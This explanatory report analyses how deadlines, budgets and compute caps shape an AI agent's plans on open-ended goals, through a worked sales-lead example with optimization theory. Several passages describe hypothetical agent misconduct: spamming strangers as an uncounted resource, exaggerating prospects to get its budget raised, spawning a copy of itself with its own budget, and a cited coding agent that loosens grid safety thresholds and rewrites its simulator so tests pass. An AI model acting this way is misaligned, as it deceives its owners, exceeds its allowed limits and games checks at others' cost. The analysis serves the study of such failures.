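# Deadlines, budgets and resource caps on open-ended tasks given to AI agents

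## What does it mean to bound "as many as possible"?

Many jobs people give to AI systems have no natural end. A user can ask for more sales contacts or a deeper survey of a market, and there is always another contact or source to find. People therefore bound such jobs with a deadline, a spending limit or a cap on computing.

Suppose a small company tells an AI sales agent on Monday to get as many leads as possible by Friday, and gives it $400 for advertising. A lead is the contact details of a possible customer. The agent can buy search ads, look through public directories, write to strangers and put a sign-up form on the company's website.

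An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that pursue goals, often stated by a user in ordinary language, with much less human oversight or help than earlier systems needed. The model only produces text. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, runs the model in a loop: it passes on the task, carries out any tool call in the model's text (such as a web search or an email), returns the result and calls the model again. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the part that runs this loop and decides when to stop, while other developers use "scaffold" for all of the software. Developers count and bill the model's work in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. A sample price list in *Setting Limits*,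 a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists one model at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, and that the spread of agents drove much of the rise.

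### Goals with an end and goals without one

By Wednesday evening the agent has 90 leads. It is hard to say whether it has finished, because more leads would always be better. In principle there is a largest number it could collect by Friday, but the agent can't tell when it has reached that number, so it will stop only when the week ends or it runs out of ideas.

"As many leads as possible" is a maximization goal, meaning that more is always better and no result counts as finished. "Get 150 leads" is a target goal, which the agent meets once it has 150. Writers on software and robotics make the same distinction in different terms. Molina (2020), in *What is an intelligent system?*, separates conditions that a system must bring about, and discards once achieved, from "preferences to optimize", which rank the options but never indicate that the goal has been satisfied. For van Lamsweerde (2001),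 in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, "achieve" goals generate behaviour, while "optimize" goals only compare behaviours. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, even deny that optimization is a goal in the narrow sense, since it specifies no value to reach and so has no definite end.

A cap is an upper limit on a resource that the agent uses for the task: time, money, tokens, tool calls or actions. "By Friday" and "$400" are both caps. They limit the means, whereas "150 leads" limits the result, and the difference is easy to see in symbols. Let *N(p)* be the number of leads that a plan *p* brings in, *T(p)* the moment at which it ends and *C(p)* what it spends on advertising. The company's instruction then reads:

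- find the plan with the largest *N(p)*, among plans with *T(p)* ≤ Friday and *C(p)* ≤ $400.

The target version reads:

- find any plan with *N(p)* ≥ 150.

The company can also combine them and ask for 150 leads by Friday for at most $400. Unlike the original request, this one can fail, if the agent has only 120 leads at the deadline, or succeed early, if the agent finishes on Wednesday.

Online advertisers have for years been able to give an instruction much like the company's. Google offers a bidding strategy called "Maximize conversions" (conversions are valuable actions such as purchases or sign-ups). According to Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding*, the strategy tries to spend the whole daily budget to get as many conversions as it can, and campaigns that use it are "limited by budget" by design. Advertisers who have been spending well below their budget may see spending jump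 after they switch. For advertisers with a fixed return in mind, Google instead recommends "Target CPA" (cost per action), which aims for an average price per conversion. Despite its name, Target CPA doesn't set a target goal in the sense above, because a target of $8 per lead specifies the price of a lead but not the number of leads.

Target goals have a complication of their own, which Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with much material on AI alignment, brings out with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. The entry defines a "task" as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" plainly fails the definition. Filling a cauldron by 1 p.m. looks as though it passes. Give the enchanted broomstick a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least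 90% full in time and 0 if it is not, and no outcome can score above 1. But a broomstick that maximizes *expected* utility can never be wholly certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or its memory may be faulty. Another bucket always raises the probability a little, so there is an endless series of plans, each with more effort than the last, for which

E[*U* | *p*₁] < E[*U* | *p*₂] < E[*U* | *p*₃] < …

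and the workshop floods, deadline or no deadline. The sales agent could go the same way with 150 leads. Some of the addresses may be dead, and ten more would make it slightly surer of having 150 good ones. Arbital's repair is to accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 and then do no more. So a target goal brings work to an end only if the agent also treats "sure enough" as enough.

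### What a cap can measure, and how firmly it holds

Two caps with the same wording can work quite differently. The first thing to settle is what the cap counts.

| Resource | What uses it up | In the leads task |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Everything, including waiting | The hours until Friday evening |
| Working time | Model calls and tool use, without the waiting | Perhaps four hours of activity across the week |
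| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Directory pages, drafts of messages |
| Money | Whatever spending the cap's owner chose to count | $400 of advertising, but not the bill for tokens |
| Tool calls | Each use of a tool | Searches, page visits |
| Outward actions | Each act that reaches other people | Emails to strangers |

Clock time exceeds working time whenever an agent waits. UK AISI's software excludes from working time the pauses in which an agent waits for a person's approval or for an overloaded model service, and the manual warns that a run can therefore last much longer than its working limit. Docker's *Budget*, a manual page for a tool that runs agents, explains that the tool counts working time because a budget on clock time could expire during the user's coffee break. An agent that sends 200 emails on Tuesday and waits for replies until Thursday uses two days of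 clock time and almost no working time.

An uncounted resource is anything the agent uses up that no cap measures. The company in the example has set a deadline and an advertising budget but no limit on emails, so the patience of the people who receive them is an uncounted resource.

A limit is enforced if software outside the model imposes it whatever the model does, and advisory if the model is told about it and should respect it but nothing imposes it. The $400 limit is enforced if the money is on a prepaid card, but advisory if it appears only in the written instruction while the agent holds the company's ordinary card. Likewise, the Friday deadline is enforced if a timer shuts the process down, but advisory if it is only stated in the instruction. Commercial products offer both forms. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, which documents a feature of the Claude models, calls the feature's token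 budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model gets a running countdown and paces itself by it, but may overrun to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt. A separate setting cuts off the model's output at a fixed length on each request.

An advisory limit has no effect unless the agent can see it. A limit can be enforced without the agent seeing it, but then the agent cannot plan around it. For example, an agent spending from a prepaid card whose balance it cannot check may run out of money halfway through a campaign.

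A cap is binding if it stops the agent before the agent would have stopped by itself. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, a guide to spending caps for Anthropic's hosted agents, writes that an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost", so the software records whether a run stopped because the agent finished or because the budget ran out. When there are several caps, the first to run out may end only one line of work. If the sales agent spends its $400 by Wednesday noon, it can carry on with directories and emails until the deadline. Economists call the extra progress toward the goal that one more unit of a capped resource would bring the cap's shadow price. In UK AISI's tests, where each exercise has a right answer, a run that hits a limit nearly always scores as incorrect, but when the goal is "as many as possible", runs ordinarily end by hitting a limit.

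Finally, somebody can raise the cap. In the system Avilla describes, the operator can raise the cap on a paused agent, which then resumes where it left off, or remove the cap for good. Docker's tool deliberately makes raising the cap less convenient. It doesn't offer a prompt to continue, so the user has to edit the configuration file. It matters a lot to the company whether $400 is final or the agent may come back on Thursday and ask for $200 more.

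### Timeboxing

Project managers used the term "timeboxing" well before anyone applied the idea to AI agents. In timeboxing, a team fixes its time and resources in advance and lets the scope, or the amount of work it completes, vary. A team ordinarily works until it reaches its goal. Under the rule in Agile Alliance's *Timebox*, a glossary entry from an association of software practitioners, the team instead stops when the time is up and evaluates what it has accomplished.

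Timeboxing comes from software development. NASA's Project Mercury ran half-day timeboxed rounds of programming in the early 1960s, according to *History of Iterative and Incremental Development*. Agile Alliance dates the "timebox" as such to 1988, when it was central to Scott Schultz's prototyping method at a spin-off of the chemical company Du Pont. It also cites James Martin's chapter on timeboxing in the 1991 book *Rapid Application Development*. An early magazine column on the method, *Within the Timebox, Development Deadlines Really Work*, places the first use in Du Pont's fibers division, which was automating its factories and needed complex software quickly.

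The column also argues that a team with good tools can build the first 75% of a system's functions fairly fast. The next 15% may take as long as the first 75%, and the last 10% needs repeated refinement, though users can often do without much of it or wait for a later version. A fixed deadline therefore cuts the slowest part of the work. O'Reilly's *The Bottom Line on Timebox Development* repeats Martin's productivity figures of about 80 function points (a measure of software size) per person per month at Du Pont, against 15 to 25 with other methods. These figures come from an advocate of timeboxing and from a single company, so they are better evidence of what the technique's supporters believed than of what another firm could expect.

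"As many leads as possible by Friday, with $400" resembles a timebox in that the time and money are fixed and the amount delivered varies. But a software team using a timebox starts from a finite list. In the Agile Business Consortium's *Timeboxing*, a chapter from the handbook of the DSDM project method, the team ranks its requirements by priority and drops the lowest when time runs short. A product that misses the agreed acceptance criteria counts as undelivered, and unfinished work does not pass automatically into the next period. A timebox therefore has a maximum scope and a minimum quality. The company has given its agent neither, so the number of leads has no set limit and the quality of each lead can fall. The team should also set the deadline or choose the functions itself, because the method works badly under pressure to meet an impossible date, but nobody asked the sales agent whether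 Friday was realistic.

### Does a limit on means change the aim?

The case for finite budgets is partly that they make decisions simpler. *The advantage of not being open ended*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a woodcutter who has ten hours to divide between sharpening an axe and felling trees. Once the total is fixed, there is a best moment to stop sharpening, and an onlooker can check the calculation. Without a total, there may always be a reason to sharpen further, and an AI that can improve its own abilities could keep doing so for a very long time. The post calls for both a finite budget and a criterion by which the computer can tell that its solution is good enough. A commenter on the post argues that limited resources are not sufficient if the goal stays open-ended, because the AI is then searching for ways around the limits and its makers can only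 hope that the search fails. The commenter would aim instead for goals that need only limited resources in the first place. Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services likewise bounds the result as well as the resources and the time.

In the notation used above, the caps determine which plans are available and the goal ranks them. Real agents separate the two less clearly. A language model reads "as many leads as possible", "by Friday" and "$400" in a single message, much as an employee would, and may take the small budget and short deadline as signs of how much effort the company wants. It may equally take them as the only two limits it has to respect.

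On Thursday afternoon, the company might find one of two agents. One has a respectable list, some money left over and nothing further planned. The other has spent every dollar and is looking for other ways to bring in names before the deadline. The question is whether a limit on resources can turn the second agent into the first by changing the results it works towards and when it treats the job as done, or whether the limit only changes how far it gets.

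## What does a cap change in a maximizer's best plan?

A strict maximizer always picks the highest-scoring plan available to it. Language models are not strict maximizers, but we can calculate exactly what a cap does to one, and the result shows which way an open-ended goal pushes any agent that takes the goal literally.

### The price inside a budget

If we ignore the deadline for now, the company's instruction is to maximize *f(x)*, the number of leads from a plan *x*, subject to *cost(x)* ≤ *B*, where *B* is the advertising budget.

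Suppose the agent has to decide how to split its $400 between ads on two search engines. Spending *x* dollars on the first brings 8√*x* leads, and spending *y* dollars on the second brings 6√*y*. Returns diminish on both because the most likely customers respond first.

Lagrange's method replaces the limit with a price. The agent may spend what it likes, but it loses λ leads for each dollar over the budget and gains λ leads for each dollar under it. Its score becomes

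*L* = 8√*x* + 6√*y* + λ(*B* − *x* − *y*)

and the task is to find the price λ, known as the Lagrange multiplier, at which the agent chooses to spend exactly *B*.

1. At the best plan, a tiny change in *x* cannot raise *L*, so the derivative of *L* with respect to *x* is zero. This gives 4/√*x* = λ.
2. The same reasoning for *y* gives 3/√*y* = λ. The last dollar therefore brings equally many leads on both engines. Otherwise the agent could gain by moving a dollar from one to the other.
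3. Rearranging gives *x* = 16/λ² and *y* = 9/λ², so total spending is 25/λ². Setting this equal to *B* gives λ = 5/√*B*.
4. Putting *x* and *y* back into the lead formulas gives a total of 50/λ, which is 10√*B*.

With $400, the agent spends $256 on one engine and $144 on the other, and gets 128 + 72 = 200 leads. The multiplier is 5/√400 = 0.25.

The multiplier is also the budget's shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable result rises with *B*. If the company adds a dollar, the agent gains about λ leads whichever engine it spends the dollar on, because the last dollar spent on each engine brought in λ leads. Autor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *14.03/003 Math Tools Review*, a set of economics course notes, prove the general version and check it on a rectangular fence. A fence 40 units long encloses at most 100 square units. The multiplier predicts that one more unit of fence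 will add 5 square units, and the true gain is 5.06. In the leads task, $401 buys 200.25 leads, as predicted.

| Budget | Most leads the agent can get | Leads from the next dollar (about) |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 50 | 1 |
| $100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| $400 | 200 | 0.25 |
| $1,600 | 400 | 0.125 |

After spending $400, the agent has paid an average of $2 per lead, but the next lead would cost about $4. After it has spent $1,600, the next lead would cost about $8.

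At every budget in the table, the agent ranks plans by the number of leads they produce, and it never has enough. A binding cap therefore limits how many leads the agent gets without changing what it pursues. The cap also gives the agent a measurable gain from having the cap raised, and this gain is largest, per dollar, when the budget is smallest. If a company cuts an overeager agent's budget from $400 to $25, the agent gets a quarter of the leads, and each dollar it can add to its budget is now worth four times as much to it.

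### Caps that do not bind

With square-root returns, another dollar always helps and the budget always binds. Real advertising can run out of audience. Suppose that only so many people search for the company's product in a week, and that $300 is enough to reach all of them. The agent then stops at $300. Raising the cap from $400 to $500 would bring no more leads, and removing it would bring none either, so the shadow price is zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the general rule, known as complementary slackness:

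λ × (*cost(x)* − *B*) = 0 at the best plan.

If a maximizer's best plan leaves part of the budget unspent, the spending cap doesn't change that plan. The cap can still protect the company from a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point in a bid. Unspent money doesn't show that the agent is satisfied, since the agent may have run into another limit, such as the deadline.

A shadow price describes the effect of small changes. For large ones, Boyd and Vandenberghe derive a bound. In the leads task, changing the $400 budget by *u* dollars leaves the agent with at most 200 + 0.25*u* leads. Adding $1,200 could bring at most 300 more leads, but the real gain is 200. Cutting $300 must lose at least 75 leads, and it actually loses 100. The shadow price at $400 therefore overstates the gain from a large increase and understates the loss from a large cut.

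### Where the incentive goes

Once the $400 limit constrains its plan, the agent still gains from any way to get another lead without exceeding the limit, and from any way to raise the limit.

The agent can try to get more leads from the same budget. Better wording and search terms might raise the yield from 10√*B* to 12√*B*, so $400 would bring in 240 leads instead of 200. The agent would have needed $576 to get that many with its old ads. Most companies set budgets partly in the hope of this kind of improvement.

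Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, measured how much agents gain from planning around a budget. They took 765 tasks that require an agent to call outside tools, invented a price of 5 to 50 units for each call, and allowed 50 units per task. An answer scored nothing if the agent had overspent. When they told an agent built on the small model GPT 4.1 mini the prices and its spending so far, it solved 30.9% of the tasks and overspent on 32.8%. An agent built on GPT 5 nano, a reasoning model, overspent on 12.4%. The researchers then added a planner that simulates the rest of the job before each paid call and blocks calls likely to lead to overspending. With the planner, the GPT 4.1 mini agent solved 63.8% of the tasks, never overspent, and cut its average spending from 43.4 units to 24.9.

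The planner also used about three times as many tokens, which the budget did not count. The experiment shows how well an agent can do by using more of an uncounted resource to save a counted one. It doesn't show an agent discovering this exchange on its own, because the researchers built the planner themselves.

In the leads task, the agent can email strangers without spending any of its advertising budget. If it emails 100,000 people and gets 2 leads per 1,000 messages, it adds 200 leads, as many as its whole budget bought. It would have needed another $1,200 to get those leads from ads. The expression for *L* has no term for the annoyance to the people it emails, so the best plan is to keep sending as long as messages bring in any leads.

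A maximizer would send the emails whether it had $400 or $4,000 for ads, because they add the same 200 leads either way, so the cap on advertising didn't cause it to send them. A tighter budget makes emailing more attractive only when emails and ads compete, for example because both reach the same customers. Emails then become more valuable because they can reach customers the agent can no longer afford to reach with ads.

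In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world, where limited resources make it impossible to raise them all without end. They give a robot an objective that mentions only some of these attributes, and prove that if its optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not have been final.

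Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only revenue and engagement into its objective. As it optimizes, the total value to the designers rises at first, levels off and then falls. A deadline may therefore help by stopping the robot while the total is still rising. They can guarantee an improvement if the person revises the objective at short intervals and the robot neither wastes resources nor changes the world too fast for those revisions. Friday may be a short deadline for a salesperson, but an agent that can send 100,000 emails in an afternoon may do most of the damage by Monday night.

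The deadline gives the agent a different way to raise Friday's count, because problems that appear after Friday do not reduce it. The agent can accept addresses without checking them, and the sales staff will find out next week that many are useless. It can ignore spam complaints that will later make email providers filter the company's messages. Or it can promise a free one-hour consultation to everyone who signs up by Friday. If that brings 60 more leads, the staff may owe 60 hours of work the following week. The agent will also prefer an ad that brings 10 leads on Thursday to one that brings 30 on Monday, because Monday's leads do not count. People whose budgets expire at the end of the year face a similar temptation.

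Finally, the agent can try to raise or get around the limit itself. Another $200 would raise the best result from 200 leads to about 245. Asking the company for it takes a minute, so a maximizer asks, and may exaggerate how promising the ads look. It could also claim free trial credit from an advertising platform, or start a second copy of itself with its own budget. The mathematical model rules all of this out by excluding every plan that costs more than *B*. But a real cap is a card, a timer or a person's decision, and the agent's actions can affect all of them. Its possible plans therefore include persuading the owner to allow $600 and then spending it, and the shadow price indicates roughly what each extra dollar is worth. How often agents break rules to get such a gain has to be measured by experiment.

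### Caps that leave little to optimize

A cap can also be so tight that maximizing hardly matters. Suppose the agent has ten minutes, no money, twenty messages and no access to the website. It can write to twenty past customers or copy some names from a directory. It still picks whichever brings more leads, but both plans are ordinary. Extreme plans turn up when an agent can search through a great many possibilities. To prevent them, caps have to be tight on all the important resources at once, since an agent with no money but unlimited email can still write to the 100,000 strangers.

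Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study this middle ground between uselessness and danger. Their agent has a fixed objective that only imperfectly captures what its designer wants. In one example, a coding agent runs software for a power grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. A very capable version loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which lowers the outage count, and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with such an objective does worse than one that acts with no knowledge, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what they want.

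They then restrain the agent. It chooses probabilities *P* over its possible policies so as to maximize

β × (expected score) − *D*(*P*, *P*₀)

where *P*₀ spreads its choices evenly over the best policies available to an agent with no knowledge, *D* measures how far *P* departs from that baseline, and β sets how hard the agent optimizes. A very large β brings back the unrestrained agent, and a β near zero leaves the harmless but useless baseline. Marklund and colleagues prove, under a mild condition, that however little information the designer can supply, some objective and some β above zero do better than the baseline. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

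The proof shows that a good setting exists, but not how the company could find it. It also applies to a limit on how far behaviour departs from the baseline, not to a limit on spending. Marklund and colleagues name two practical counterparts: keeping a trained model close to the model it started from and stopping its training early. A $400 advertising cap does neither, and mass emailing is a large departure from ordinary behaviour that would use none of the $400.

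### The same price when decisions unfold over time

So far the agent has chosen its whole plan on Monday. In practice it spends a little, looks at the results and decides again. A Markov decision process describes such a problem by its states (for example the day, the money left and the leads so far), the actions available, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds limits on what the policy uses up:

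- maximize over π: E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)]
- subject to: E[Σ γᵗ *cᵢ*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)] ≤ *Bᵢ* for each resource *i*.

Here *r* is the reward at step *t*, *cᵢ* is the amount of resource *i* used at that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The Lagrangian again exchanges limits for prices. For fixed multipliers λᵢ, the agent faces an ordinary problem without caps, in which each step earns

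*r* − Σ λᵢ*cᵢ*.

If each dollar spent counts as a loss of 0.25 leads, an action that gets one lead for $2 has a net gain of 0.5 leads, and an action that gets one lead for $10 has a net loss of 1.5 leads.

For any set of prices, the best value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best capped result. The duality gap is the smallest difference between the two across all sets of prices. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that this gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Under those conditions, replacing the caps with the right prices leaves the best value unchanged. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already proved a similar result for problems with a countable number of states.

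The leads task illustrates the main idea of the newer proof. The agent can get 100 leads with $100 or 300 leads with $900. If it tosses a coin to choose between those plans, it spends $500 and gets 200 leads on average, so the best result for an average of $500 is at least 200. The curve of best results against budgets therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and its slope gives the price.

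A weakness of this formulation is that it limits only average spending, so the agent in the coin-toss example can spend $900 half the time against a cap of $500. A prepaid card would not allow that. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a different kind of limit, a cap on the highest cost at any single step, such as "never more than $100 in one day". It proves that a gap can remain between the capped problem and its priced version even when some policy satisfies the cap with room to spare. Charging the agent a price for breaking such a cap may therefore fail to reproduce the best plan that respects it.

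The agent usually doesn't know beforehand how well each ad will work, either. The standard model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average payoffs it does not know. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, add budgets to it:

1. In each round the learner picks an arm.
2. It observes a reward and the amount of each resource that the arm consumed, all on a scale from 0 to 1.
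3. The process stops as soon as total consumption of any resource *i* exceeds its budget *Bᵢ*.

The learner tries to maximize its expected total reward before the process stops. Time is one more resource, and each round uses one unit of it. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a contractor who offers each arriving worker a price. If the worker accepts, the contractor gains one completed job and the price comes out of the budget. An agent that pays referral fees for leads would face the same problem.

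Suppose the agent has 40 working hours and $400, and for simplicity that returns do not diminish. An hour of buying ads costs $20 and brings 10 leads. An hour of searching directories costs no money and brings 4. If the agent only buys ads, it runs out of money after 20 hours, with 200 leads. If it only searches directories, it gets 160. If it spends 20 hours on each, it gets 280. Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Knapsack based Optimal Policies for Budget–Limited Multi–Armed Bandits*, make the general point that under a budget, a sequence of different arms (options) may beat repeating the single best one.

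Badanidiyuru and colleagues approximate the best policy by a linear program, which treats average rewards and costs as certain. If ξₐ is the number of rounds spent on arm *a*, the program is:

- maximize Σ ξₐ*r(a)* subject to Σ ξₐ*cᵢ(a)* ≤ *Bᵢ* for each resource *i*.

The planning problem has a dual, a companion program with the same optimal value, which assigns each unit of a resource a value in leads. In the example, an hour is worth 4 leads and a dollar is worth 0.3. An hour of ads uses one hour and $20, which are together worth 4 + 6 = 10 leads, the same number the ads bring in. So the deadline has a shadow price, as the budget does, and one more working hour is worth 4 leads.

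Suppose the agent can now send 25,000 emails an hour. An hour of emailing brings 50 leads and uses time worth only 4 leads, so the agent sends all 100,000 messages in four hours and finishes the week with 464 leads. If the company then limits the agent to 10,000 emails, messages become a counted resource with a shadow price of 1.84 leads per thousand, and the agent would also gain from a higher email limit.

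A learner can estimate such prices as it goes. One algorithm that Badanidiyuru and colleagues propose updates its estimate of each resource's price after every round and picks the arm that seems to offer the most reward for the resources it uses, valued at those prices. It collects less reward than a policy that knew all the averages from the start, but the gap shrinks towards zero as a share of the total as the budgets and the achievable reward grow.

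Allocation by shadow prices suits ads, where each click is worth about the same whatever came before. Liu and colleagues object that it fits tool calls poorly, because the value of one call depends mostly on what its result makes possible later. For instance, a $500 customer database may bring no leads until the agent uses it to decide whom to contact. An agent with $400 can't buy it, so another $50 may be worth very little, but another $100 might bring in a hundred leads. The shadow price at $400, which measures the value of the next dollar, wouldn't reflect that gain, so the agent would have a stronger reason to get the cap raised than the price suggests.

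## How can an algorithm give a good answer whenever time runs out?

So far, this report has assumed that the agent's decisions take no time. In practice, an agent with a deadline spends part of its time working out what to do, and the week goes by while it compares directories or redrafts a message. At some point it has to stop thinking and have an answer it can use.

### Answers that improve with time

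*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) considers a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. A procedure that always takes ten seconds is useless when the robot has six, and it gains nothing from the extra time when the robot has thirty.

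Dean and Boddy proposed what they called anytime algorithms. Such an algorithm returns some answer whenever it is stopped, its answers improve with time in a regular way, and a computer can suspend and resume it with almost no overhead. One example is a route planner that starts with any workable set of delivery routes and keeps moving single deliveries to places that lower the cost of the routes. It qualifies because it always has a complete set of routes to return.

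At about the same time, Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, developed a similar approach called "flexible computation", with an interest in urgent decisions such as those in medicine. In the 1990s, researchers turned to building whole systems from anytime algorithms. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, described the aim as acting after the "right" amount of thinking, since a robot that deliberates for too long performs worse.

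To judge what that amount is, a designer needs the algorithm's performance profile, a curve giving the expected quality of its answer for each amount of computing time. Suppose the sales agent ranks several hundred companies by how likely they are to reply, and that quality runs from 0 for a random order to 1 for the best possible order. A plausible profile is

*Q(t)* = 1 − exp(−*t*/10)

with *t* in minutes. The ranking reaches 0.63 after 10 minutes, 0.86 after 20 and 0.95 after 30. Dean and Boddy also consider profiles of other shapes. Quality may stay at zero until the procedure finishes and then jump to its final value, or it may rise in a straight line without limit. The number of leads on a list can rise in nearly a straight line for as long as the directories last.

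Designers usually estimate a profile by running the algorithm on many past problems and averaging the results. The average can mislead, because a mean quality of 0.6 may come from runs that all reach 0.6 or from runs of which 60% succeed completely and the rest fail. A probabilistic profile gives the chance of each level of quality at each time. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies this idea to language models by estimating, for each token budget, the chances that the model has answered correctly, answered wrongly or not finished. More tokens may help an unfinished run finish correctly, but a run that ended in a wrong answer needs a fresh attempt.

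### Interruptible and contract algorithms

Russell and Zilberstein distinguished two kinds of anytime algorithm. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped at any moment, without warning, and still give an answer. A contract algorithm must be given its total time before it starts, and may have no answer if someone stops it early. Given eight minutes, a contract version of the ranking program might spend two minutes gathering data, five scoring companies and one sorting them. If the company stops it after six minutes, it will still be scoring and won't have produced a ranking.

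Knowing the time in advance lets a program choose a method that fits, so contract algorithms are often easier to design. A standard construction turns any of them into an interruptible one:

1. Run the contract algorithm with an allotment of 1 minute, then start it afresh with 2 minutes, then 4, then 8, and so on. Always keep the answer from the latest finished run.
2. The runs up to and including the one of 2ᵏ minutes take 1 + 2 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 minutes in total.
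3. Suppose an interruption comes at time *t*, and the last finished run had 2ᵏ minutes. The next run would have finished at 2ᵏ⁺² − 1 minutes, so *t* < 2ᵏ⁺² − 1 < 4 × 2ᵏ.
4. Therefore 2ᵏ > *t*/4. If a longer allotment never gives a worse answer, the answer in hand is at least as good as the contract algorithm's answer for *t*/4 minutes.

The interruptible version thus needs at most four times as long to reach a given quality. The worst case comes just before a run ends. If the company interrupts just before minute 31, the 16-minute run is almost complete, but the best finished answer comes from the 8-minute run. Doubling is the best fixed multiple. When each run is *r* times as long as the one before, the factor is *r*²/(*r* − 1), which is 4 for *r* = 2 and 4.5 for both *r* = 1.5 and *r* = 3. The guarantee holds only after the first run has finished.

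This bounds how much an agent can lose by not knowing its limit. The agent's work needs to be interruptible if it can't see an enforced limit, or if it can see a Friday deadline but the company might end the job on Wednesday. Some agent software sends a wrap-up message shortly before the cut-off, which gives the agent a short contract for its last few steps.

### Dividing thinking time

An agent may have several problems to think about at once. Dean and Boddy call dividing computing time among them "deliberation scheduling". If extra time brings diminishing returns on every problem, the best policy is to give each small slice of time to the problem where it brings the largest gain. Time spent on a problem after its deadline is wasted, so their procedure starts at the last deadline and works backwards.

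Suppose an agent is preparing notes for two sales calls, one in 10 minutes and the other in 20. Both sets of notes follow the profile above, but the second customer is worth three times as much. Only the second set can use the final 10 minutes. With those minutes reserved for it, an eleventh minute on the second set would add about 0.11 in value, while the first minute on the first set would add 0.10. The agent therefore also gives the second set part of the first 10 minutes, until one more minute would add the same value to either set. The first set gets about 4.5 minutes and the second about 15.5.

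This is the same balancing of gains used to split the $400 between two search engines. It fails for procedures that produce nothing until they finish, as it did for the $500 customer database.

### When is more thinking worth its cost?

Scheduling divides up a fixed amount of time. To decide how much time to use in total, the agent needs a measure of how much is lost by taking longer. It should stop when the expected gain from computing a moment longer is less than the loss.

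Suppose each minute spent on the ranking costs 0.02, in the same units as quality. The net value after *t* minutes is

*U(t)* = 1 − exp(−*t*/10) − 0.02*t*

Another minute improves quality by about 0.1 × exp(−*t*/10). Setting this equal to 0.02 gives exp(−*t*/10) = 0.2, so *t* = 10 × ln 5, or about 16 minutes. Quality at that point is 0.8. The algorithm could gain most of the remaining 0.2 by running longer, but the extra time would be worth more than the improvement.

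| Limit on the ranking program | Stops after | Quality | Quality minus cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline of 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Deadline of 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Deadline of 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.998 | −0.20 |
| Price of 0.02 per minute, no deadline | 16 minutes | 0.80 | 0.48 |

A program that maximizes quality under only a deadline uses all the time it is given, because more time always improves quality a little. In the hour-long run, the last half hour raises quality by less than 0.05 but carries a time penalty of 0.6. A program that counts this penalty stops by itself, and a longer deadline would not change when it stops.

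The two limits can stop work on a single problem at the same time. At 10 minutes, the next minute would add about 0.037, which is the deadline's shadow price, and a program that lost 0.037 from its score for each minute it ran would also stop after 10 minutes. The stopping times differ when some problems are harder than others. Suppose an easy ranking has exp(−*t*/2) in its profile and a hard one has exp(−*t*/40). A 10-minute deadline gives each of them 10 minutes. With a deduction of 0.02 per minute, the program stops the easy ranking after 6.4 minutes, at a quality of 0.96, and the hard one after 8.9 minutes, at a quality of only 0.2, because further work would then add less than 0.02 per minute. Whether the company would be happy with the second result depends on whether 0.02 reflects what a minute is worth to it.

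A price on time also stops work partway only if returns diminish. If an hour of searching directories always brings 4 leads, and the company values a lead at $8 and an hour at $10, the agent should continue until it exhausts the directories or reaches some other limit. If the company values an hour at $40, the agent should never start, because the 4 leads are worth only $32. An instruction to find "as many leads as possible" doesn't include the $8 value, so the company has to supply a value for a lead before an agent can apply the rule.

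### Watching a run as it goes

The calculation above fixes the stopping time before the program starts, from its average profile. A particular run may get stuck early or turn out unusually well, and a program can use that information if it monitors its own progress. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001), by Hansen and Zilberstein, treats this as a sequence of decisions. If *U(q, t)* is the net value of stopping at time *t* with quality *q*, the value of the best policy is

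*V(q, t)* = max { *U(q, t)*, Σ *P*(*q*′ | *q*, Δ*t*) × *V*(*q*′, *t* + Δ*t*) }

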